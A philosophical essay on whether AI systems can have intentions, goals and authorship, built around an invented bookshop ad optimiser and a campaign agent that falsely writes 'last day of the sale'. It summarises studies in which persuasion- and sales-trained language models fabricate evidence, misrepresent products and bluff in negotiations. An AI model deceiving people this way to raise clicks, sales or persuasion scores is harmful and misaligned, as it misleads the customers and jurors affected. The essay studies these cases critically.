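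The optimiser comes closer to meeting these conditions than one might expect. Its objective resembles a favourable attitude to clicks, its estimate of 2.6% resembles a belief that showing B will bring them, and together they produce the choice in the way its engineers designed. Whether they are an attitude and a belief depends on which theory from the previous section is right. Davidson would probably have said they are not, since he denied that even animals have beliefs.

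Michael Bratman's planning theory requires more. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes his view of an intention as a commitment that constrains later thinking, so a person who has one doesn't reconsider every possible action at every moment. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agent with such a commitment has to work out how to carry it out, rules out other intentions that would conflict with it, and keeps track of whether its attempts are succeeding. If the owner intends to hold a sale on Saturday, she has to find staff for that day, can't also plan to be at the seaside, and will notice if the posters haven't arrived.

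The bookshop optimiser has nothing like an intention in Bratman's sense. It sticks to B for 80,000 views, but only because its rule never compares the options again. A more sophisticated delivery system that recalculates before every view is even further from Bratman's idea, since it reconsiders all its options each time.

### An agent with a plan

Suppose the owner replaces the optimiser with an agent, a language model that can use software tools and keep notes over many steps. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes systems like this already in use, which have persistent memory, break a goal into smaller ones and adapt their strategies over time. The campaign below is invented, like the bookshop.

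At nine, a shop owner gives an AI marketing agent access to the shop's advertising account and asks for as many clicks as possible by evening. The agent writes a plan in its notes: test three themes (new arrivals, the café and the sale) until noon, then spend the rest of the budget on the best one. At ten the platform rejects one of the pictures, and the agent replaces it and keeps to the plan. By noon the sale ads have the most clicks. The agent notes that people who fear missing a bargain click at once, and it writes "last day of the sale" in an ad, although its records show that the sale runs for another week.

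The plan looks a lot like an intention in Bratman's sense. It gave the agent problems to solve, such as the rejected picture, and kept it from starting on a fourth theme at eleven. But a plan in a file is an intention only if it governs what the agent does next. We could test this by editing the file halfway through the morning and checking whether the agent's afternoon work changed too.

The agent can also answer Anscombe's question, perhaps by saying that it wrote "last day of the sale" to make people hurry. But language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so the answer is good evidence only if that reason actually led to the phrase. The note from noon is better evidence than a later explanation, because the agent wrote it before the advertisement and had it available while writing. People also make up reasons afterwards, so we shouldn't hold the agent to a standard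 they would fail.

Berkich thinks the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity went some way towards meeting Davidson's conditions. Mission control chose the destination, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared routes and planned their own way there. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and grants that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes. The campaign agent has a far richer account of what its actions will lead to than a rover avoiding rocks does, but the same doubt applies to it.

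### A definition we can calculate

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the intention with which an agent acts. In its simplest example, Alice waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. More generally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed.

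For an agent with a single score to raise, the central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\,U\,] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\,[\,U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows and $\hat{\pi}$ is another it could have followed. $U$ is its utility, the score it tries to raise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average value it expects. $Y$ is a set of outcomes, and $W$ is the set of situations in which we guarantee them. The left side is the utility the agent expects from $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from $\hat{\pi}$ if, in the situations $W$, the outcomes $Y$ were the same as under $\pi$. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given situation if the inequality holds for some $Y$ containing that outcome and some $W$ containing that situation, and would fail if we removed anything from $Y$ or $W$.

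In the bookshop case, $\pi$ is showing B for the remaining 80,000 views, $\hat{\pi}$ is showing A, and $U$ is the number of clicks. B brings 2,080 clicks and A brings 1,600. If each view goes to a different person, and everyone who would click on A would also click on B, then 480 people click only if they see B. If those 480 were guaranteed to click whichever text they saw, showing A would also bring 2,080 clicks, and the condition would hold because B would bring no more clicks than A. If only 479 of those clicks were guaranteed, it would fail. So the optimiser intends the 480 extra clicks. It doesn't intentionally cause the other 1,600, because those people would have clicked on A too.

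Ward and colleagues make the same point about a recommender that tries to maximise viewing time. If someone falls asleep with the app running, the recorded viewing time goes up, but the system didn't intend this, since the time would have gone up whatever it showed.

The requirement that nothing in $Y$ be superfluous excludes outcomes that merely accompany the intended ones. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and she wouldn't give for just one of these benefits. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. If all three benefits were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would have no reason to give, so she intends all three. Guaranteeing her a place on the mailing list as well would make no difference, so she doesn't intend that.

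### Means and side effects

Whether the system intended readers to believe that the sale was ending depends on its own model of what causes what. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

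They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its model, a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Getting the money lies on such a path, but destroying the car doesn't. Bob would have just as much reason to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so destroying it is a side effect, though he may well still be to blame for it.

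For text B there are four possibilities, depending on what the system's model contains.

| In the system's model, the false belief... | Clicks from B | Clicks from A if people held the belief anyway | Does the system intend the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not appear | 2,080 | The model can't represent this | No |
| produces all the extra clicks | 2,080 | 2,080 | Yes, as a means |
| produces half the extra clicks | 2,080 | 1,840 | Yes, together with whatever produces the other half |
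| appears but produces no clicks | 2,080 | 1,600 | No, it is a side effect |

The bookshop optimiser belongs in the top row. If its two estimated click rates count as a model, that model includes texts and clicks but not people's beliefs. The optimiser therefore intends to get clicks but doesn't intend to mislead anyone, even if B won the trial only because it gave people a false belief.

According to the campaign agent's noon note, by contrast, the advertisement gets clicks by making people afraid of missing a bargain, and they will have that fear only if they think the sale is ending. If the note reflects the model that guided the agent, then the agent intends people to believe the sale is ending, as a means to getting clicks. The falsity of the belief is still a side effect, since a true belief would have worked just as well. This is no excuse, because human liars usually don't need what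 they say to be false either, and would often be glad if it were true.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

We usually can't read a system's model of the world directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which we guarantee an outcome whatever the system does and see whether its behaviour changes. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so collecting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. These results support Turner's warning that a system may not aim at what its training rewarded.

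They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana" once, and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but carried on when the user said "apple". In another version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys and then bananas, as one would expect if it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

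Another result was much harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may have recognised only then what it was translating. Or it may have understood all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the subject was explicit. Ward and colleagues leave both explanations open.

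The behavioural test can also give the wrong result for a system as simple as the bookshop optimiser. Suppose a rumour convinces the whole town that the sale ends today. If B's advantage came from that belief, A would now do just as well, and a fresh trial would no longer favour B. If the optimiser then switched to A, it would pass the test for having intended the false belief, even though it had only counted clicks again. Ward and colleagues warn that a very broad range of systems can pass the test, and that the observer's model has to match the system's own. A better test here would be to tell the system about the rumour without letting it run another trial. The optimiser has no way to use that information, while the campaign agent might infer that the urgent wording no longer helps.

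*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) uses two measures to assess whether an agent acted with intention. The scope of agency is how far the agent could influence an outcome, and the intention quotient is how close it came to doing everything it could to bring that outcome about. High values on both are evidence of intention. If the scope is too small or the quotient is middling, the method examines what the agent would do in similar, counterfactual situations.

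The optimiser could have given the false text any share of the 80,000 views, from none to all, and it gave it all of them. It therefore gets the highest possible quotient both for spreading the falsehood and for getting clicks. If the honest text had won the trial, the optimiser would have given the false one no views. Its quotient for spreading the falsehood would then have fallen to the minimum, while its quotient for clicks would have stayed at the maximum. Together, the two cases show that it was aiming for clicks.

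### Persistence and bargaining

Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) argues that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it. As part of that argument, it reports two experiments on behaviour that courts treat as a sign of intent. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server that checked its users' identities. The experimenters sabotaged the work with missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. They ran 50 trials, randomly varied the order and severity of the failures, and logged the agent's reasoning and actions.

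The agent never switched to a different goal in any of the 50 trials. When it gave up, it reported what was blocking it instead of substituting an easier task. It rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think severe obstacles forced it to abandon its approach, for example by switching to another programming language, while mild ones encouraged small repairs. In several trials counted as giving up, the agent had written complete code that the sabotage prevented from running.

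This is decent evidence of commitment in Bratman's sense, since the agent kept its goal and changed its means. But with only fifty trials, an agent that abandoned its goal 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of never doing so. Blocking the agent's path is also only half of the test we need. The other half, which Ward's test would cover, is to put a working server in place at the start and check whether the agent stops building one.

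In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to keep costs down, keep its terms flexible and get access to the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template contract or a list of tactics. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, usually in under half of the permitted rounds. The agents produced terms that were not in their instructions. They also bluffed by opening with extreme offers and inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints.

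An invented budget ceiling is similar to an invented last day of a sale. Both are false statements that put pressure on someone, and no person told the system to make them. But agents are trained on human writing, which presumably includes a lot about haggling, so they may have reproduced the usual tactics without working out what the other side would believe. It would help to know whether an agent still claimed to have a tight budget after the seller offered the lowest possible price.

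Gervais and Nay say that they tested only some aspects of autonomy, in controlled conditions, and that their results don't represent all AI systems or establish consciousness or moral agency. In describing the experiments, they don't name the models tested or give success rates. They also report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. They take this as a further illustration of autonomy, but it also weakens the findings, because an AI system was the first to judge how purposeful other AI agents were.

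Chiappetta and Mahari propose grading such behaviour by scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (acting without prompting), temporal commitment and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels. They say the scale measures "intentionality", by which they mean behaviour that resembles acting on an intention. A graded scale suits these systems better than a yes or no, since the campaign agent clearly has more of these features than the optimiser. But an average can hide a low score for foresight, which matters most for text B. A system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level without anticipating any effect on the people who read its advertisements. Chiappetta and Mahari say that their scale is a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

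### Does an intention need a mind?

All these measures could be irrelevant if an intention requires a mind. In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that computers can't act at all. Following Hector-Neri Castañeda, she held that to form an intention is to endorse a thought such as "I shall do this". Thinking this requires a first-person perspective, which no description of oneself can replace. Oedipus could sensibly demand that someone find the killer of Laius because he didn't know that he was the killer. Baker thought that rule-governed processing could never produce this perspective. She concluded that computers can't make promises or assertions, and can't lie, since lying requires an intention to deceive.

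Berkich objects that this is too demanding even for people. He imagines a caveman, Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and climbs a tree. Thog climbs intentionally, but if he had to stop and endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree", the tiger might well catch him. In later work, Baker herself allowed that infants and animals have a simpler perspective. A dog that wants a bone and remembers where it is will dig there, reasoning from its own point of view without any concept of itself. Berkich thinks this may leave room for a minimal kind of machine agency. He also thinks Baker's idea of programming was too narrow, because machines can gather information from their surroundings that no programmer gave them. The optimiser's click rates are an example, though collecting information doesn't make something self-conscious, and Berkich doesn't claim it does.

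Another doubt is whether an AI system's words are about anything in their own right. John Searle distinguished states that are from things that are about something only because of an outside source, which *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) calls derived intentionality. On this view, the agent's note at noon is about readers only because people can interpret it that way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's contrary argument that a model's words can be about the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and outside facts. The overview points out that even if Grindrod is right, this wouldn't show that the model does the mapping intentionally. It finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them.

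This dispute hardly matters for the bookshop optimiser, which has no intention to mislead even by the permissive tests, but it matters a great deal for the campaign agent. If an intention is whatever plays the right part in planning and choosing, the agent may well have intended to deceive. If only a self-conscious thinker can have intentions, the agent just behaved as a deceiver would. The permissive view seems better for predicting what the agent will do next, since an agent that treats false beliefs as a means to clicks will probably look for other false beliefs that work. But successful prediction doesn't refute Baker, who was asking what an intention is.

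### Can it manipulate people without meaning to?

We readily say that algorithms manipulate us, but manipulation is often thought to require an intention or some other state of mind. In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) ask what to make of this talk if machines have no such states. One answer is that a machine without a mind can't manipulate anyone, though people may use it to manipulate others. The alternative is an account of manipulation that doesn't mention intentions.

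An account of manipulation that doesn't require intention can easily include too much. Pepp and colleagues explain the problem in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University post that describes a man called Daniel. Another person's influence floods him with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him, so bypassing someone's reasoning isn't enough for manipulation. Pepp and colleagues are optimistic that a revised account could cover algorithms and leave out cases like Daniel's, and they tentatively favour changing our concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines.

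In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Michael Klenk starts from the person affected and argues that manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains, in the relevant sense. Technology can enable an injustice, so it can leave people manipulated whether or not it has a mind.

If manipulation requires intent, the bookshop optimiser did not manipulate anyone. Text B was false and may have misled thousands of people, but nobody manipulated them unless the owner or someone at the platform meant the text to mislead. The campaign agent could be a manipulator, but only if it really has intentions.

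If manipulation doesn't require intent, text B may be manipulative whichever system chose it, though perhaps not just because it is false. Someone who reads that a sale ends today and decides to go this afternoon is reasoning well from a false premise. If manipulation means bypassing reason, the text would count as manipulative only because of the pressure of the deadline, which can make people click before they think. On Klenk's account, the careful reader could be manipulated too, if giving people false information to win their business does them an injustice. Calling the advertisement manipulative on either account would describe what it did to its readers, but wouldn't settle who should answer for it.

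## Are its goals its own, or the wants of the people behind it?

The bookshop's delivery algorithm aims at clicks because the owner, who wants customers, chose clicks from a menu. The platform offers that menu because it makes money from advertisers like her. So one could say that the software has no aims of its own and only manifests those of the owner and the platform. But "manifest" has two meanings, and the answer for text B can depend on which one is meant.

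### Revealing a want and being part of one

The legal scholar Elise Bant uses "manifest" in two senses in her theory of corporate intention. To manifest a state of mind can mean to reveal one that exists elsewhere, as a blush reveals embarrassment. Someone who covers her face is still embarrassed. It can also mean to constitute the state of mind. A country's hostility towards its neighbour may consist of its tariffs, troop movements and speeches, with no further hostility behind them. Companies may be similar. A company has no brain, so if it wants anything, its wants presumably consist of its budgets, targets, bonuses and the instructions it gives to staff and software.

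One way to tell a system's goals from the wants of the people behind it is to imagine removing the system. If the bookshop owner closed her advertising account, she would want customers just as much as before, so the software can only reveal her want. This is harder to say about a platform. Horwitz and Tham reported for Reuters, from Meta's internal documents, that the company bans an advertiser only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the estimate is lower but Meta still suspects fraud, it charges the advertiser higher rates, which is meant to deter fraudsters. The report, as carried by the Gulf Times, cites a document from late 2024 that puts Meta's revenue from one category of scam advertisements at about $7 billion a year. Meta's spokesman said the documents give a selective and distorted view.

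If we want to know how much Meta wants to be rid of fraudulent advertisements, we could ask its executives. But the 95% threshold looks like part of the answer too, because it settles how much suspicion the company will put up with before it turns an advertiser away. (It needn't show greed, since a lower threshold would also ban more honest advertisers.)

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Software that only reveals a want can misrepresent it, as text B does if the bookshop owner wanted only honest custom. Software that is part of what makes a firm want something can't misrepresent that want in the same way, though other parts of the firm may conflict with it. We'd call a setting a mistake if the firm corrects it on the day someone notices the problem, but it is much more plausibly part of what the firm wants if the firm keeps it for years and pays bonuses on the results.

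### What a click shows

The advertiser wants sales, the platform wants revenue, and the people who see the advertisements want many things, most of them unrelated to advertising. These wants coincide when someone who needs a book finds the shop. They diverge with text B, which may bring the owner clicks without increasing sales and gives readers a false deadline.

Readers' clicks decided the trial, but they don't necessarily show that the system gives people what they want, because people click for many reasons. *NaiAD* (2026), a dataset of advertisements placed inside AI-written answers, includes a scale for rating how likely someone is to click. Its guidance mentions curiosity, a discount, having free time and needing the product.

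Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people who see text A want to buy a book today, and half of them click. Another 150 clicks come from the other 9,900 people, who are curious or bored or touched the screen by accident. The total is 200 clicks, as in the bookshop trial. A click is evidence that someone wants to buy a book, since it raises the chance from 1% to 25%, but three out of four people who click don't want one. Text B could then get its 260 clicks, a 30% increase, by attracting 60 more people who don't want to buy a book.

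Researchers who study advertising in AI answers distinguish clicking on an ad from approving of it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asks people separately which of two ads they would be more likely to click, which seems more trustworthy and less manipulative, and which they prefer overall. Click intent is also hard to measure. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) notes that it was the only dimension the makers of NaiAD could not calibrate stably.

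The documents that Horwitz and Tham describe contain a real case of the problem. Users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system is meant to match advertisements to a user's interests. These users presumably wanted what the advertisement promised, such as a cheap phone or a good investment, and falsely believed they would get it. The system treated their clicks as a desire for more such advertisements.

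Engineers know clicks are imperfect, but the alternatives have problems too. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) reports tests of several training signals for part of a live advertising system. Training on views hurt engagement, and purchases and similar actions were too rare, as purchases had been for AdLlama. The engineers also tried weighting clicks by duration. This should discount accidental clicks but would give extra weight to a click from someone who spends five minutes on the bookshop's website trying to learn whether the sale really ends today.

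### The case for borrowed goals

If the system doesn't reliably serve the readers' wants, it may serve the wants of the people who built it. The philosopher Elena Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that an AI system's goals always belong to people. She grants that a system can work out how to reach a goal and even set its own sub-goals, as the campaign agent did when it planned to test three themes before noon. But she says these sub-goals serve a higher goal that people set.

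Popa relies on an account of "minimal agency" by Barandiaran and colleagues. Something has minimal agency if it is distinct from its environment, does something there by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. Animals can meet the last condition because they have the goals of survival and reproduction, even if they can't represent those goals. An AI system can meet it only through a goal that comes from the people who research, design and approve it. Popa calls human goals "constitutive" of artificial agency because, without them, the system would not be even a minimal agent.

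Popa's main example is an app that monitors a user's mental health and, when it is uncertain, overestimates the risk of self-harm. This is a sensible way to err because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, a reason we can't find by studying the app's calculations. Popa thinks her view has a practical advantage because people can state the goals behind a learning system and compare them with what it does, even though its workings are often opaque.

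This fits text B less well. The health app's designers and the doctors who recommend it want much the same thing. But the engineers who built the bookshop's optimiser wanted it to pursue whatever goal an advertiser selects, while the bookshop's owner, who had no part in designing it, wanted customers and selected clicks as a stand-in. Text B succeeds by the engineers' standard but may fail by hers. So even if Popa is right that the goal is borrowed, we still have to ask whether it is borrowed from the engineers or the owner.

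Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, goes further and denies that AI systems have agency in any meaningful sense. He thinks agency requires one's own intention, an internal representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision, whereas AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. If their behaviour looks spontaneous, that is because developers built in randomness or something went wrong. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, its manufacturer or operator modifies it, which Rehak takes as a sign that it is a tool. Like Baker, he thinks AI systems can't lie, though his reason is that a liar has to know the truth. The organisations that deploy them do have interests and may know the truth.

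The point about modification proves little, since employers correct their staff too. Rehak's claim that AI systems lack internal representations is hard to reconcile with the evidence that language models represent places and dates. Popa gives a reason to keep the idea of minimal agency. The shape of a hammer makes its use obvious, but a long and partly unintelligible chain of causes connects a learning system's design to what it does, so calling both tools leaves out a useful distinction. Popa and Rehak agree, though, that the goals come from outside, and this is the more serious argument against saying a system has goals of its own.

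### Where people's own wants come from

People's desires come from outside too. Evolution gave us our taste for sugar, parents pass on their ambitions, and much advertising exists to create new wants. If goals that came from outside couldn't be our own, hardly anyone would have goals of their own. Popa could reply that evolution has no purposes, while engineers do. But if parents bring up their daughter to love the violin because they want a violinist in the family, her love of it still seems to be hers, even though they had a purpose.

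Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) suggests that the difference lies in the desires people have about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so when he takes it, he is moved by a desire he doesn't endorse. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has desires and may reason very well about how to satisfy them, but doesn't care which of them moves him. Course notes from Pomona College explain that neither has free will on this view. The addict's will isn't the one he wants, and the wanton has no wants about what his will should be.

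The bookshop optimiser is a wanton at best. It can compare two texts by their clicks, but it can't represent its own objective, let alone want a different one. An engineer could add a second program that changes the objective from clicks to purchases whenever complaints go up, and the system would contain a state about its own goal. But the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should count as what the whole person wants. The objection is stronger against the second program, because the engineer chose its aim too.

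The campaign agent might write in its notes that it would rather not use false deadlines. This preference would count as endorsement only if it governed what the agent did. We could test that by letting the agent choose its own objective many times, with the offer worded differently each time. If it kept choosing honest advertising and accepted fewer clicks as a result, we'd have some reason to say it endorsed that goal.

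Alfred Mele thinks endorsing a desire isn't enough to make it one's own, because the desire's history matters too. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he describes Ann, a philosopher who came to value hard work over many years, and Beth, who is just as gifted but more relaxed. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now endorses hard work as sincerely as Ann does, but Mele denies that Beth's devotion is autonomous, since the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her mental life.

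Training the bookshop optimiser differed from brainwashing Beth, despite the resemblance, because Beth already had values and could reflect on them. The optimiser had neither values nor that ability, so its engineers had nothing to bypass. A closer comparison is a case from Mele's later work, in which a goddess assembles a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie deliberates like anyone else, but philosophers disagree about whether he acts freely, and Mele doesn't commit to an answer. A model that had settled values before engineers retrained it to win clicks would be more like Beth, if we could show that it had those values.

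An optimiser can meet some of the conditions for having a goal of its own. Its objective guides its choices, and the engineers needn't have overridden an earlier goal to install it. The bookshop optimiser fails Frankfurt's condition because it has no attitude to its objective. An agent built on a language model might meet it, if endorsement is a matter of what governs choice. To have a history like Ann's, the agent would also need a chance to examine and revise its goals over time.

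### When a model departs from its instructions

If a system did something its instructions forbade, that might be a sign of a goal nobody gave it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for customers leads models to break their instructions. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon and told them to write a sales pitch "while staying true to the provided description".

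Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty buyers with different characters. Each buyer read two pitches, wrote down its thoughts and chose one pitch. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model writing the pitches learned to imitate those that most buyers chose. In the second, text feedback, it also learned to predict the buyers' thoughts. El and Zou then used 1,024 new products to compare the models before and after training. GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

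| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

One of the misrepresentations was about a Garmin watch case. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described the case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

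El and Zou say in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but their detailed results show that these figures come from two different methods of training Llama. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3% increase, along with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, where the sales gain was 5.9. The "increase in sales" is also a margin in percentage points above an even contest between two pitches, so it isn't an estimate of how much more a shop would sell.

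The absolute changes are small. Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60% means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand, and Qwen's rise from 0.91% to 1.43% means about five. In two of El and Zou's three detector runs, the untrained Llama and the one trained with text feedback had the same share of pitches flagged, 2.54%. Qwen's rise under rejection fine-tuning was more consistent, but that model won almost no extra sales. These results are weak evidence that the models sold more by misrepresenting more.

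A second set of simulated buyers, defined only by facts such as age and income, gave better evidence that training made Llama misrepresent more. With text feedback, its win rate reached 57.09% and its misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Misrepresentation was higher in every trained run than in any run of the untrained model. But Qwen's win rate rose even more with these buyers, to 57.75%, while its misrepresentation rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a model can apparently learn to sell better without misrepresenting much more.

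The detector is another weakness. It tested whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct, which isn't quite the same as whether the pitch says anything false about the product. It agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales examples, but that check was too small to rule out that it wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, and even that error rate would account for a large part of such low totals.

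The simulated buyers are also limited. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and none of them could receive the product and find that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou tested one model on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This suggests that its persuasiveness carried over to humans, but only 38 people made those choices, and the test doesn't show that false claims persuaded them. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

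### Later experiments

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that rewarding persuasion can produce falsehoods. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so it was easier to tell when the model made something up. Another AI model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that likelihood over three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

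With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training raised the smaller model's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they acted as an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for. The same AI model played the juror and judged the fabrications, so these results share some limits with El and Zou's. The prosecutors also began using phrases like "I urge you to update your belief", which might work better on a simulated juror than on a human one.

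Studies of other tasks have had mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that bargaining agents became deceptive when training rewarded only good deals, even though the training also kept them close to the original model. AdLlama's drift penalty also keeps the model close to the original, so it may offer less protection against deception than one would hope. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of online training. The rate rose by 2 points when the reward favoured the business and fell by 2 when it favoured honesty.

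### A goal of its own, or a badly chosen score?

The simplest explanation of these results is that people asked for two things and rewarded only one. El and Zou told the model to make sales and be truthful, but they selected what it learned from by each pitch's effect on the buyers. If a model becomes less truthful under this training, it fails at one thing people wanted because it follows a score they chose to get another. Wei and colleagues found that honest techniques such as appeals to logic were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Their reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so the models learned whichever techniques they tried that worked.

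They then changed the reward. Without the formatting bonus, the new version was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 - 0.3 \sum_k x_k$$

$\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's probability of conviction at the start and after the third round. Each $x_k$ is 1 if the model used the $k$-th of eleven forbidden strategies, such as false information or threats, and 0 if it didn't. A forbidden strategy now increased the model's reward only if it moved the juror by more than 30 percentage points. Over 200 training steps, the models' use of these strategies fell by more than half. The smaller model's persuasiveness rose by only 27%, compared with about 75% in the earlier training without penalties. If the falsehoods came from a bad proxy, we'd expect a better one to remove many of them, as it did here.

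The tendency does not seem to belong only to the score. The fabrications appeared in roles where the models had received no training, so the models had acquired a general disposition. When Wei and colleagues defined the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt, this helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes identified a strategy as forbidden just before using it. Unlike Frankfurt's addict, who wants to stop, they showed no sign of wanting to.

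There is also some evidence that falsehood itself wasn't the models' goal. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether their fabricated claims were true, they often said yes, and they got worse at spotting fabrications as training continued. Further training made them almost perfect at this, but they still used forbidden strategies about as often as before. An agent that deceives on purpose uses its knowledge of what is false, but that knowledge seems to have made hardly any difference to what these models did.

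We can't tell whose goal a model is pursuing just by removing its incentive to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played an automated trading system. One prompt gave them only this role, while another added an objective and a reason to hide things. According to the paper, even deception under the first prompt wouldn't show that the strategy originated in the model, because it could have come from the human writing used in its initial training.

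It may be more useful to ask who can change the goal. The bookshop owner can change the delivery algorithm's goal from the menu, so there is little reason to call that goal the algorithm's own. She has less control over a text generator that has learned in training to invent deadlines, a habit that came from a score other people chose. Its developers can retrain it, but she can only give it instructions, which may work no better than they would on a stubborn employee.

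## Who is the author of an advertisement no person wrote?

Suppose a customer hurries to the bookshop because of text B, finds that the sale isn't ending, and complains. The owner could answer that she didn't write the advertisement and had never seen it, and the customer could reply that it was the shop's advertisement. Both would be right, because being the author of some words can mean several things.

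The sociologist Erving Goffman separated three roles in his 1979 essay *Footing*. The animator speaks the words or otherwise puts them out. The author, in Goffman's narrow sense, chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the one whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but when a government spokeswoman reads out a statement drafted by an aide, she is the animator, the aide is the author and the government is the principal.

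In the bookshop case, the platform is the animator, since its software put text B on people's screens. The text generator composed the sentence, so it comes closest to being the author. But Goffman's author also selects what to express, and a generator that has learned which phrases draw clicks may not be trying to express anything. The engineers and the people who wrote the old advertisements in the training data influenced what the generator was likely to write, but none of them composed this sentence. The shop is the obvious candidate for principal, since the advertisement appears in its name and concerns its own sale.

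Banks regularly take positions in words that no person composed. When a customer opens her banking app, a program shows her a balance that no employee has worked out or read. The bank can't dismiss the figure as the program's opinion, because it has told its customers that they can rely on what the app shows. It took its position before the program produced the figure. So words can have a principal even when no person is their author.

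The bank's case is easier than the bookshop's, though, because a programmer wrote the words around the figure, and a fixed rule determines the figure from the customer's deposits and withdrawals. No such rule connects what the generator writes to what is true of the bookshop.

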